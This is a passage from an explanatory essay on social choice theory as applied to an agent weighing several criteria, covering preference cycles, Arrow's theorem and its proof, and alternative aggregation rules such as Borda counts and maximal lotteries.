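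The final option can even be worse than the first on every criterion. Suppose an agent divides 100 hours of machine time among three tasks, and each criterion favours more time for one of them. The agent accepts any change that a majority of the criteria favour:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| After the first change | 50 | 40 | 0 | 90 |
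| After the second change | 60 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| After the third change | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Each change gives two tasks more time and one task less. After three changes, all three tasks have less time than at the start, and 80 hours go unused.

McKelvey's theorem describes the outcomes that a suitable series of comparisons can reach, but these may be far from where an agent would end up in practice. Feld, Grofman and Miller found in *Limits on Agenda Control* that, in spatial models of voting, moving the outcome towards the centre of the range is much easier than moving it away. They expect plausible series of votes to end near the centre.

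### What lowers the risk

Cycles cannot occur if all the criteria are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged in a line so that each criterion ranks options lower the further they are from its top option in either direction. For example, a driver choosing a speed might find that 80 km/h is best for fuel economy, 100 for comfort and 120 for punctuality. Comfort and punctuality both rank 100 above any lower speed, and comfort and fuel economy both rank it above any higher speed, so 100 beats every other speed by majority.

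With three options, being single-peaked means that one option never comes last on any criterion. *Partial single-peakedness* (Feld and Grofman, 1986) lists two other conditions that prevent a cycle: one option never comes first, or one option never comes second. The three philosophers meet none of these conditions, because each comes first, second and last once.

Criteria are unlikely to be single-peaked by chance. With seven options, only 64 of the 5,040 possible rankings, about 1 percent, are single-peaked on a given line. Even one criterion that is not single-peaked on that line can create a cycle. If 50 criteria rank the options ABC, 50 rank them BCA and one ranks them CAB, then A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50.

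Feld and Grofman also give a condition that allows for exceptions. Opposite rankings, such as ABC and CBA, cancel out in every comparison, so removing them in pairs doesn't change the majority preference. With three options, that preference is transitive if and only if the remaining rankings are single-peaked or more than half of them are the same. For example, Guilbaud gives the rankings of Condorcet's sixty voters as 23 ABC, 17 BCA, 2 BAC, 10 CAB and 8 CBA. After cancelling, 15 ABC, 17 BCA and 8 CAB remain. Each option comes last in one of these rankings, so they are not single-peaked, and the largest group has only 17 of the 40 votes, so there is a cycle.

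If most voters in a large electorate rank the options at random, their votes nearly cancel out, and a small group with similar views can determine a consistent result. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model in which every voter leans towards the same ranking. As the electorate grows, the probability that this ranking's top option wins overall approaches 1.

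An agent with three criteria benefits much less from such a tendency. Suppose each criterion has an even chance of following a shared ranking of three options and otherwise ranks them at random. The risk of a cycle is then 2.8 percent, half the risk when all three rank at random. With hundreds of criteria, the risk would be close to zero.

Giving the criteria unequal weights may not make cycles less frequent. If one criterion has more than half of the total weight, it decides every comparison, so there can be no cycle. But if three criteria have weights of 48, 48 and 4 percent, any two still outvote the third, so the agent has the same cycles as with equal weights.

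Inconsistent answers from the criteria themselves are a greater danger. In *Collective Choice with Uncertain Domain Models*, Richards (2005) simulated groups of voters who agreed about which options were similar, each preferring options close to their own favourite. Fewer than 5 percent of cases had no overall winner. When each group of voters had its own view of which options were similar, the share rose to at most about 20 percent. When voters kept their favourites but answered all other comparisons haphazardly, the share reached 90 percent with ten options.

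### Requiring more than a simple majority

Bar-Hillel and Margalit's example showed that even a rule requiring eleven of twelve criteria to agree can cycle among twelve options. *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence* (2015) uses the general version of this result. To rule out cycles among m options for every profile and any number of criteria, the required share of criteria must exceed (m − 1)/m, which is two-thirds for three options, three-quarters for four, and eleven-twelfths for twelve.

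The reason is the same as in the example with twelve criteria. Each criterion disagrees with at least one of the m preferences in the cycle, so at least one preference has the support of at most (m − 1)/m of the criteria. This limit is lower for shorter cycles. At exactly (m − 1)/m, a cycle can occur if the criteria rank the options in rotation, as those twelve do.

For an agent with few criteria, this leaves few usable rules between majority voting and unanimity. A rule that requires all but one of the criteria to agree rules out cycles only if there are fewer options than criteria. With five criteria, for example, requiring four to agree prevents cycles among four options but not among five.

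A high threshold also leaves the agent without a preference between most pairs. If twelve criteria rank two options independently and at random, the chance that at least eleven agree is 26 in 4,096, or about one in 158. As with a veto rule, the method used to settle the remaining pairs can reintroduce cycles.

### Agents that judge by random samples

Some agents cycle only some of the time because they use new random samples for each comparison. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, studied an agent that compares options whose quality varies, such as restaurants. For each comparison, the agent draws one new sample of each option's quality and prefers the option with the better sample. With three options, the chance that its three choices form a cycle is at most 8/27, or about 30 percent.

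Their example reaches this limit. Restaurant A has a quality of 4 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, B has 3 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, and C always has 2. The agent prefers A to B with probability 5/9, B to C with probability 2/3 and C to A with probability 2/3. The chance that all three preferences hold, forming a cycle, is 20/81. The chance of the opposite cycle is 4/81, so the total chance of a cycle is 24/81, or 8/27.

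The limit does not apply to every agent that chooses at random. Rubinstein and Segal found a slightly higher limit of one in three for a mixture of orderings. Each ordering agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the probabilities of these preferences add up to at most 2. The chance of a cycle is greatest when each probability is 2/3, as with the judge who picks one criterion at random for each comparison. It is then 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3.

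Neither limit applies to an agent that counts criteria without error, since it cycles every time if its profile is cyclic. Both limits also apply only to three options. As the number of options grows, the probability that an agent using random samples makes at least one cycle can approach 1.

### Why these figures may not fit a real agent

Impartial culture probably overstates how often majority preferences cycle in elections. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) describes the assumption as highly unrealistic and cites a simulation with 15 voters whose preferences depended on their positions in a political space. An overall winner existed in 98 percent of cases with three options and in 59 percent with 50 options. Under impartial culture, 15 voters choosing among three options produce an overall winner 92 percent of the time.

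For an agent's criteria, impartial culture may instead underestimate the risk of a cycle. Sauermann showed that an overall winner is least likely when each criterion's ranking is drawn independently from the rotated rankings, which for three options are ABC, BCA and CAB. With three criteria and three options, the risk of a cycle is then 22 percent, four times as high as under impartial culture. Criteria can resemble this case if each option's strength on one criterion comes with a weakness on another, as May arranged for the marriage partners in his experiment.

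Discarding inferior options also raises the risk of a cycle. An agent, or whoever prepares its menu, will often drop any option that is worse than another on every criterion. Of the 216 profiles for three criteria and three options, 114 contain such an option. All 12 profiles with cycles are among the other 102, so the risk on a menu without such options is 11.8 percent.

It is therefore better to estimate the risk from options that the agent actually meets, by ranking the options in a sample of its real menus on each criterion and counting how often the majority preferences form a cycle.

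Even this estimate fails if somebody else chooses the menu to exploit the agent. Twenty options contain 1,140 sets of three. With three criteria and random rankings, an average of 63 of these sets produce cycles, and an opponent who knows the rankings needs to find only one.

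## Choosing another rule: what Arrow's theorem permits

A designer who knows that majority voting among an agent's criteria can cycle will look for another rule. Kenneth Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the order in which each criterion ranks the options, which is all the designer has if nobody can say how much safety is worth a given amount of speed. Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, no such rule can meet all five of the conditions he set out, so the designer has to give up at least one condition.

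### The five conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states the conditions for voters. For criteria, they come to this:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile, including profiles in which a criterion ranks some options as equal.
2. A complete and transitive result: the agent has a verdict on every pair of options, and the verdicts form a ranking, perhaps with ties.
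3. Weak Pareto: if every criterion puts A strictly above B, the agent prefers A to B.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the verdict on A and B depends only on how each criterion ranks A against B. If two profiles agree on that, the verdict is the same in both, however much they differ about C.
5. No dictating criterion: there is no criterion such that the agent always prefers one option to another when that criterion does, whatever the other criteria say.

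Pairwise majority meets every condition except the requirement of a transitive result. Without transitivity, the order of comparisons can decide the winner. Suppose the judge of the three philosophers compares two of them by majority and then compares the winner with the third. The philosopher left for last always wins. If Dina meets Ellie first, Dina wins and then loses to Fumi; if Ellie meets Fumi first, Ellie wins and then loses to Dina. Arrow later defended transitivity because it makes a choice independent of the path that leads to it.

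### Three criteria leave eight rules

With three criteria, three options and no ties, a rule can return any of six rankings for each of the 216 profiles, so there are more than 10¹⁶⁸ possible rules. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) shows how few of them satisfy Arrow's conditions.

Independence means that the rule must decide each pair separately. Together with weak Pareto and transitivity, it also forces the rule to treat all pairs alike, so if depth and elegance outvote funniness on one pair, they do so on every pair. When all three criteria agree, the agent follows them. When they split two to one, the rule can side with the two or with the one, and it must settle this for each of the three criteria that might stand alone. This leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidates:

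- No criterion can win alone (one rule). This is majority voting, which cycles on the philosophers' profile.
- Exactly one criterion can win alone (three rules). It also wins whenever another criterion backs it, so it dictates.
- Two criteria can each win alone (three rules). Suppose these are elegance and funniness. Let depth rank the options A, B, C, elegance B, A, C and funniness A, C, B. Elegance alone puts B above A, funniness alone puts C above B, and all three put A above C. The agent prefers A to C, C to B and B to A.
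- Every criterion can win alone (one rule). The philosophers' profile then produces its usual cycle in reverse.

Only the three dictatorships always return a ranking.

### The proof for any number of criteria

A group of criteria is decisive if, for any two options, the agent prefers one to the other whenever every criterion in the group ranks it higher, however the other criteria rank them. The standard proof starts with a decisive group and shows that a smaller group inside it is also decisive. By weak Pareto, all the criteria together are decisive, and a decisive group with one member is a dictator.

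The first step is to show that a group is decisive if it wins a single comparison against the opposition of all other criteria. Suppose the group puts A above B, every other criterion puts B above A, and the agent prefers A to B. By independence, the agent does the same in every profile with this split. Now take a third option, C, and a profile in which the group ranks the options A, B, C. The other criteria put B above both A and C, and may rank A against C in any way. Three things follow:

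- The agent prefers A to B, because of the split.
- It prefers B to C, because every criterion does.
- It therefore prefers A to C, by transitivity.

This result holds however the other criteria rank A against C, so by independence the overall ranking puts A above C whenever the group does. A similar profile, in which the group ranks the options C, A, B and the other criteria put both B and C above A, shows that the overall ranking also puts C above B whenever the group does. Repeating these two steps extends the result to every pair of options.

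The second step is to split a decisive group in two and show that one part is decisive by itself. The philosophers' profile is enough for this. Suppose depth and elegance together are decisive. Both put Ellie above Fumi, so the judge prefers Ellie to Fumi. The judge's view of Dina and Fumi then settles the matter:

- If the judge prefers Dina to Fumi, depth has won alone, because elegance and funniness both put Fumi above Dina. By the first step, depth is decisive.
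- If not, Fumi is at least as good as Dina. Ellie is better than Fumi, so Ellie is better than Dina. Elegance has then won alone, because depth and funniness both put Dina above Ellie. By the first step, elegance is decisive.

The argument also works if "depth", "elegance" and "funniness" each stand for a group of criteria that share a ranking. One can therefore start with all the criteria, split them, keep a decisive part and split that part again. If the number of criteria is finite, this ends with a single decisive criterion, which is a dictator. So a rule that meets the first four conditions must break the fifth.

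*The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) uses the usual names for the two steps, field expansion and group contraction. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Arrow* contains a computer-checked proof that follows the one in Amartya Sen's 1970 book. The theorem requires a finite number of voters, since *Alternative proofs of Arrow's general possibility theorem* notes that some rules meet Arrow's conditions when there are infinitely many.

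*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) proves that any rule with the other four conditions returns, for some profile, a cycle that runs through every option. Such a rule therefore cannot guarantee that cycles will stay among a few mediocre options and leave a clear winner at the top. The paper's definition of a cycle allows ties, as long as at least one preference in the cycle is strict.

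### A dictator, a fixed ranking or fewer profiles

Grossi (2021) remarks in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* that some conditions on voting rules are more intuitive than others but that none is beyond question.

When one criterion dictates, the others can still break its ties. An agent might go by safety first, by price when two options are equally safe, and by speed when they also cost the same. This lexicographic rule meets the other four conditions, but it lets the smallest gain in safety outweigh any difference in price. Ignoring small differences in safety would avoid this, though it could bring back cycles, as it does for Tversky's employer, who disregards IQ differences of up to three points.

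Giving up weak Pareto gains little. A rule that returns the same ranking for every profile meets the other conditions, but its ranking does not depend on the criteria. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) cites a theorem by Murakami and Wilson as showing that weakening the condition does not help much either.

Limiting the profiles works if the designer can rely on the limit. With an odd number of criteria whose rankings are always single-peaked on the same line, majority voting meets Arrow's other conditions, provided that no criterion always holds the middle position.

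### Asking only that strict preference be transitive

Besides ruling out cycles, Arrow's second condition requires that if the agent ranks A equal to C and C equal to B, it also ranks A equal to B. A designer could drop this requirement on ties and ask only that strict preference be transitive. The economist Charles Plott showed that the agent's choice would still not depend on how it divides up its options.

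Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that the gain is small. Suppose a rule accepts every profile, gives a verdict on every pair, keeps strict preference transitive, and meets weak Pareto and independence. Then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on social choice sets out, the rule is an oligarchy. Some group of criteria, the oligarchs, has two powers:

- The agent prefers x to y whenever every oligarch puts x strictly above y.
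- The agent never prefers x to y if even one oligarch puts y strictly above x.

A dictatorship is an oligarchy with only one criterion in it. At the other extreme, the oligarchy includes every criterion, and the agent counts two options as equal unless all the criteria agree on which is better. Under this rule, the agent counts all three philosophers as equal.

The designer has to choose between an agent that ignores criteria and an agent that rarely prefers anything. If the oligarchs rank two options independently and at random, two oligarchs agree half the time, three a quarter of the time, and five one time in 16. A smaller oligarchy settles more pairs, but a criterion outside it can affect the result only when at least one oligarch ranks the two options equally and the others don't conflict.

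Ties that are not transitive can also lead the agent to a worse option. Suppose one criterion ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them C, A, B, and both are oligarchs. The agent prefers A to B, but counts A and C as equal, and C and B as equal. If it swaps freely between equal options, it can go from A to C and then to B, which both criteria rank below A.

Wentworth's committee with vetoes leaves two options unranked where the oligarchy would declare a tie, so it gives up completeness and keeps transitivity. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2023), in *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice*, trace this way around Arrow's theorem to John Weymark's 1984 work.

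Nishimura's transitive core leaves fewer gaps. *The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2012) presents it as a way for an observer to infer what is good for somebody with cyclic preferences, but it also applies to majority preferences. It keeps x above y only if every option at least as good as x is also at least as good as y, and x is at least as good as every option that y is at least as good as. If one option beats three others that form a cycle, the core ranks the winner first and leaves the other three unranked among themselves. It also leaves the three philosophers unranked. Because how it ranks two options depends on their relations to the rest, a majority rule with this correction gives up independence as well as completeness.

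### Asking only for no cycles

A designer can ask for still less, namely that no chain of strict preferences returns to its start. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved in 1977 that under some further conditions this leads to a criterion with a veto. The agent then never prefers x to y if that criterion puts y strictly above x. In the version that Bossert and colleagues give, the conditions are these:

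- There are at least three options, and at least as many options as criteria.
- The rule accepts every profile, gives a verdict on every pair and never produces a cycle.
- The verdict on two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two (independence).
- The same split among the criteria leads to the same verdict on any pair (neutrality).
- Extra support for an option never costs it a win (monotonicity).

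The rotated rankings that Bar-Hillel and Margalit used for their twelve criteria show why a rule that gives no criterion a veto can produce cycles. Without a veto, each criterion loses at least once, so by neutrality and monotonicity it loses on any pair where all the others oppose it. If there are as many options as criteria, rotated rankings produce a cycle of pairwise preferences, each opposed by only one criterion, and the agent accepts them all.

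When there are more criteria than options, the veto may belong to a group of criteria. According to *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, in any division of the criteria into no more groups than there are options, at least one group has a veto when its members agree. For example, with five options and 100 criteria, any division of the criteria into five groups of 20 gives at least one group such a veto.

This can be acceptable. Suppose an agent has four criteria and three options, and prefers one option to another only if at least three criteria do. Then no single criterion can veto a preference, but any two together can block one.

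A theorem by Nakamura, presented in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011), gives a general test for rules of this kind. A group of criteria is winning if the agent follows it whenever its members agree. The test uses the smallest number of winning groups that can be chosen so that no criterion belongs to all of them. The rule always leaves some option unbeaten if and only if there are fewer options than this number. For majority voting among three criteria, the number is three, because no criterion belongs to all three possible pairs. An unbeaten option is therefore guaranteed only when there are two options. If three of four criteria must agree, the number is four, and the guarantee extends to three options.

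Neutrality is open to doubt, since a designer might want different rules for different pairs of options. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, dropped neutrality and assumed weak Pareto. They found that when there are more options than individuals, some individual can still veto at least a certain number of pairs, and that number depends on how many options and individuals there are. Duggan (2016) also assumed independence and weak Pareto, and added a mild responsiveness condition. If two options are tied, the tie must break when roughly a third of the voters change their minds in the same direction. With three or more options, every such rule that avoids cycles gives some voter a veto.

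A veto may be what a designer wants for safety, but it only stops the agent from strictly preferring the riskier option. The agent may still rank the riskier and safer options as equal and then take the riskier one because of its tie-breaking rule. The designer therefore has to check that rule too.

### Dropping independence

Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed giving each option points for its position in each ranking. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. Suppose three criteria rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A:

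| | From the three criteria | From the two criteria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B wins, although three of the five criteria put A above B. If the agent removes C and counts again, the winner changes to A, by three points to two, even though every criterion puts C below B.

Withdrawing C changes the menu, whereas Arrow's condition compares two profiles over the same options. Borda's rule violates that condition too. If the two criteria rank the options B, A, C instead, A gets 8 points and B gets 7. A now wins, although every criterion still ranks A and B in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow illustrated his condition with a candidate who dies after the vote, which is a change of menu. It adds that scholars still argue over whether he confused the two kinds of change.

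Borda's rule prevents cycles if the agent awards points once, over a fixed list of all the options it may ever meet. The three philosophers then tie with three points each. If the agent instead awards points only to the options on its current menu, the rule is the same as majority voting whenever the menu has two options, and the philosophers' cycle returns.

The fixed list has its own drawback. In the example with five criteria, the agent would choose B over A even if C were never available. Whoever draws up the list can therefore change the agent's choices by adding options it will never take.

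Counting only first places also avoids cycles on a fixed list of options, but it can select an option that most criteria rank last. If three criteria rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A, then A wins with three first places, although four of the seven criteria rank it last.

*The No-Spoiler Condition for Choice Correspondences* (Lahiri, 2019) shows that rules other than Borda's also have spoilers like C. It covers rules that choose one or more options from every profile, never choose an option that another option beats on every criterion, and choose an option alone if more than half of the criteria put it first. With three or more criteria, every such rule has spoilers. To see why, suppose the judge chooses only Dina, and Ellie then drops to last place on every criterion. Fumi now comes first on elegance and funniness, so the judge must switch to Fumi,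 even though only Ellie moved and Ellie had not been chosen. The same happens, with the names changed, if the judge starts with Ellie or Fumi. If the judge starts with a three-way tie and Fumi drops to last place, Ellie and Dina should both remain, but Dina now comes first on two criteria and wins alone.

Some rules relax both independence and transitivity. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) analyses one of them, Split Cycle, which discards the win or wins with the smallest margin in each cycle of majority preferences. The remaining wins cannot form a cycle. With three options, this is Condorcet's remedy. For the three philosophers, it discards all three wins because their margins are equal.

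Dropping independence also allows tactical voting. Under Borda's rule, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was meant for honest people. A criterion that only reads a price tag won't misreport its ranking in this way, but a learned module that is rewarded when its preferred option wins might learn to exaggerate. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule that accepts every profile, always picks a single winner and can pick at least three different options either has a dictator or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting a ranking.

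### Using the size of differences

Sen proved that replacing each ranking with scores does not remove the impossibility if each criterion has its own arbitrary scale. Independence allows the agent to use only the scores of the two options it is comparing. Because the scales are arbitrary, changing a criterion's unit and zero point must not change the verdict. The agent must therefore reach the same verdict whether Dina and Ellie score 10 and 5 for depth, 2 and 1, or 1,000 and 0. Only the order of the two scores can matter, so they give the agent no more usable information than a ranking.

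The criteria need something in common, and what they have in common determines which rules become available. With the philosophers' original scores, several of these rules give the following results:

| What the criteria share | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A unit | Add the scores | Dina, Ellie, Fumi |
| Levels | Compare the lowest scores; if they tie, the next lowest, and so on | Ellie, Dina, Fumi |
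| Levels | Compare the median scores | Ellie first, Dina and Fumi tied |
| A pass mark | Prefer the option that fails on fewer criteria; one fixed criterion breaks ties | Ellie, Dina, Fumi |

Adding scores requires a common unit, but the zero points may differ. Comparing the lowest scores doesn't require a common unit, only that a 2 for elegance be better than a 1 for funniness. The last row assumes a pass mark of 2, with depth as the tie-breaker. All four rules meet the version of Arrow's conditions that applies to scores.

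The median rule also works with grades such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor", as long as the number of criteria is odd. Grades contain more information than a ranking, because they distinguish "good" against "acceptable" from "good" against "poor", but they do not show how far apart the grades are. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed this approach, insist that everyone must mean the same thing by each grade. If each criterion has its own threshold for "good", the grades add no information to the rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

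Whether one agent's criteria really share a unit, levels or a pass mark is a separate question from Arrow's theorem.

### Choosing at random

An agent can also respond to a cycle by drawing an option at random with suitable probabilities. Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984 proposed the rule now known as maximal lotteries. For any two options, let the margin be the number of criteria that favour the first minus the number that favour the second. A lottery p, meaning a list of probabilities for the options, is maximal if its expected margin against every other lottery q is at least zero:

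pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every q

Here M is the table of margins. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains the formula as a game in which an adversary cannot expect to win, whichever q they pick. Such a lottery always exists, and linear programming can find it efficiently. If one option beats all the others, the lottery picks it with certainty.

For the three philosophers, the maximal lottery picks each with probability one third. Compared with any one philosopher, its pick wins by one criterion a third of the time, loses by one criterion a third of the time, and is that same philosopher the rest of the time.

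Unequal margins lead to unequal probabilities. Among Condorcet's sixty voters, B beats C by a margin of 24, C beats A by 10 and A beats B by 6. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 60 percent, B with 25 percent and C with 15 percent. Only C beats A, but C loses heavily to B, so A is a fairly safe choice. *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (2024) describes a variant of the rule that uses only the winner of each comparison, not the margin. It would give each of Condorcet's three candidates a probability of one third.

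Maximal lotteries avoid some faults of Borda's rule. Removing options that the lottery never picks leaves the lottery unchanged, and adding near-copies of an option does not affect the chances of the others. If two separate sets of criteria lead to the same lottery, their union does too. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* proved that no other rule combines the last two properties. That proof uses only the share of voters with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends the result to finite numbers of voters, which fits an agent with a handful of criteria.

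The drawback is that the rule returns no ranking, and the agent may choose differently each time it meets the same menu. The cycle also remains, because on a menu of two options, the one that ranks higher on most criteria wins with certainty. The judge therefore still has the same cycle when comparing the philosophers in pairs, and the lottery only determines the choice when all three are on offer.

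### The rules compared

The last column shows what each rule does with the profile of the three philosophers.

| Rule | Condition given up | Dina, Ellie and Fumi |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Transitive result | Cycle |
| Lexicographic, depth first | No dictating criterion | Dina, Ellie, Fumi |
| Fixed ranking | Weak Pareto | The fixed ranking, whatever the criteria say |
| Unanimity, otherwise a tie | Transitivity of ties | All equal |
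| Unanimity, otherwise a gap | Completeness | No preference |
| Transitive core of the majority preference | Completeness and independence | No preference |
| Split Cycle | Transitivity and independence | No one defeats anyone |
| Borda count over a fixed list | Independence | All equal |
| Borda count over each menu | One ranking for all menus | Tie among all three, cycle in pairs |
| Sum of scores in a common unit | Use of rankings alone | Dina, Ellie, Fumi |
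| Maximal lottery | A ranking as the result | One third each from all three, cycle in pairs |

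## Deciding whether Arrow's conditions hold inside one agent

Arrow's theorem is mathematical, so it holds for criteria as well as for voters. It limits a particular agent only if that agent has reason to meet the theorem's conditions. Arrow defended them as principles for a society, but a criterion such as price differs from a citizen. No one has a duty to treat price fairly, price has no opinions that could change, and the agent may know how much quality a lower price is worth.

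### A person, a company and a chooser of theories

In his 1954 paper, May used Arrow's theorem as a reason to expect intransitive preferences in people whose criteria conflict. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause developed the idea in a 1986 essay named after Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. Their decision-taker ranks the same options in several ways and has to form one overall preference. Two rankings are enough for Arrow's theorem to apply, although majority voting needs three to produce a cycle.

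Also in 1986, Arrow and Hervé Raynaud published a book on industrial decisions, in which a firm compares options by many criteria. They looked for "prudent" rankings, those for which the largest overruled majority is as small as possible. For Condorcet's sixty voters, the only prudent ranking is B, C, A, which overrules the 33 votes for A over B. For the three philosophers, every ranking overrules at least one majority of two to one, so all six are equally prudent.

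Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, challenges the common view that rational choice is much easier to explain for individuals than for groups. Expected utility theory seems to support that view because it lets an observer describe a person's choices as maximising utility on a single scale. But the choices must satisfy certain consistency axioms, including transitivity, so the scale exists only if the person has already turned conflicting criteria into consistent preferences.

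The most detailed debate is about how scientists choose between theories. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treats rival theories as the options, and accuracy, simplicity and scope as the criteria that rank them. He argues that all of Arrow's conditions are reasonable here, so no acceptable rule for choosing between three or more theories can rely on rankings alone.

### Transitivity, weak Pareto, independence and dictators

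The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow expected groups to have a kind of rationality that belongs to individuals. This objection does not apply when the agent is an individual. Arrow later argued that transitivity makes a choice independent of the path to it, and this argument holds for one agent as well as for a group.

Weak Pareto also seems safe to assume. Okasha finds it undeniable that a theory better on every criterion is better overall. Amartya Sen doubted the condition for societies, because rights or equality may matter even when everyone's preferences agree. An agent's list of criteria may similarly leave something out. A car that is cheaper, faster and more comfortable than another may still be the worse choice if it is less safe. The designer can add safety to the list, but only after noticing that it is missing.

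Independence is harder to defend. Arrow argued that a society can observe people's preferences only among the options available to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument does not exclude information about a third option that is available. The argument also has little force for a program that can rank any option it receives, available or not. Okasha supports independence for a different reason, that a third theory seems irrelevant to whether one theory is better than another. However, if a criterion ranks a hundred options and puts A first and B last, that is some evidence of a large difference between them. An agent can use such evidence only by giving up independence.

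Empiricists might object to the ban on dictators and let fit with the data decide every comparison, using simplicity only to break ties. Okasha replies that data contain errors. A theory with many adjustable parameters can fit every error and then predict new data badly, so a scientist who cares only about accuracy still has reason to trade some fit for simplicity. The empiricists' rule would also need to rank the remaining criteria, and it is unclear whether simplicity or scope should come first.

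A dictator in Arrow's sense can also be harmless. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a committee of three in which one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. Zelig is always in the majority, so he meets the definition of a dictator, although he only follows others. A criterion that always duplicates one of an agent's two other criteria would be a dictator in the same way. Such duplication is possible only if some profiles never arise.

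### Does an agent with fixed criteria need a rule for every profile?

Arrow required a rule for every profile because whoever chooses the rule may not yet know how people will rank the options. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that this requirement is out of place for moral criteria. Her argument also applies to many other criteria:

1. Different profiles are different ways of ranking the same options.
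2. A person can rank the same options differently tomorrow.
3. A criterion often cannot. If one flat costs £900 a month and another £1,100, price favours the first. If the rents change, the options have changed.
4. Many profiles are therefore impossible, and the agent needs no rule for them.

*Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (Morreau 2013) shows how few profiles may remain. In its model, a theory is the set of possible worlds in which it would be true. Its fit depends on how close the nearest of these worlds is to the data, while its simplicity depends on the theory alone. With three theories that each allow a single world, different data can produce all 13 possible rankings by fit, counting those with ties, but the ranking by simplicity is always the same. Only 13 of the 169 conceivable profiles can therefore occur.

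In a larger example with seven theories and nine possible worlds, there are 511 possible sets of data and so at most 511 profiles, while an unrestricted domain would have more than two billion. Some rankings by fit are also impossible, because a theory that allows every world another theory allows, and some more, can never fit the data worse than the other does.

The argument does not cover criteria whose rankings depend on changing facts. When a driver compares three routes, their ranking by distance stays the same, but their ranking by travel time changes with the traffic. Morreau accepts that the ranking of theories by fit with the data can also change, since new observations can reverse the order of two theories. To apply his argument to an agent, we have to separate the criteria whose rankings are fixed from those whose rankings vary.

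Even where some criteria are fixed, Arrow's result may still hold. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts Morreau's criticism of unrestricted domain but points out that Arrow's result also holds for many smaller sets of profiles. He did not know whether it holds when simplicity is fixed and accuracy can vary freely. The economist John Weymark partly answered this by finding that some rules meet Arrow's other conditions if neither criterion has ties.

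One such rule always puts the simplest theory first and ranks the others by accuracy. It always gives a ranking, follows the two criteria when they agree, and compares each pair separately. Neither criterion dictates, because simplicity decides every comparison with the simplest theory and accuracy decides the rest. But the rule puts the simplest theory first however badly it fits the data. Weymark also proved that this kind of fault is unavoidable, because a single criterion decides at least one pair among any three theories.

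Hurley's argument also does not make majority voting safe from cycles. The three philosophers have one fixed profile, and majority voting cycles on it. Fixing one of three criteria does not lower the average risk either. If the other two rank three options independently and at random, 2 of their 36 combinations produce a cycle, the same 5.6 percent as when all three rankings are random.

### What one profile can contain

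If an agent has only one profile, independence has no effect, because it only constrains verdicts across different profiles. In 1976, Robert Parks proved a version of Arrow's theorem for this case, as did Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng. Both versions replace independence with single-profile neutrality, which requires the agent to reach the same verdict on two pairs of options if its criteria split in the same way over both.

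The effect is easiest to see with a longer list of philosophers. Suppose the judge never declares a tie, and depth and funniness outvote elegance in one comparison. Neutrality then requires them to outvote it in every other comparison with the same split. The judge has only the eight rules that Arrow's conditions left for three criteria. Each of the five rules without a dictator produces a cycle for some combination of three rankings, so the judge has a cycle if the list contains three philosophers whom the criteria rank that way.

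A fixed list can easily contain enough variety for this. Three criteria can rank three options in 36 ways, if it doesn't matter which option is which. Twenty options contain 1,140 sets of three, so if the rankings are random, each of the 36 ways occurs about 32 times on average. Morreau calls this kind of variety "richness" and proves a version of Arrow's theorem that relies on it instead of on an unrestricted domain. His simple model of science contains a rich set of profiles, but he leaves open whether real science does.

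Another way to make the theorem apply again is to treat A, B and C as labels for whatever options the agent meets on a given day, which would make every profile possible. Morreau and Okasha both reject this because Arrow's framework keeps the options the same from one profile to the next.

Hurley also objected to the conditions behind the single-profile theorems. The Encyclopedia illustrates the problem with neutrality using two transfers of money from Peter to Paul. In the first, Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and in the second, Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Peter opposes both transfers and Paul favours both, so neutrality requires the same verdict on each, although taking from the rich to give to the poor is very different from taking from the poor to give to the rich.

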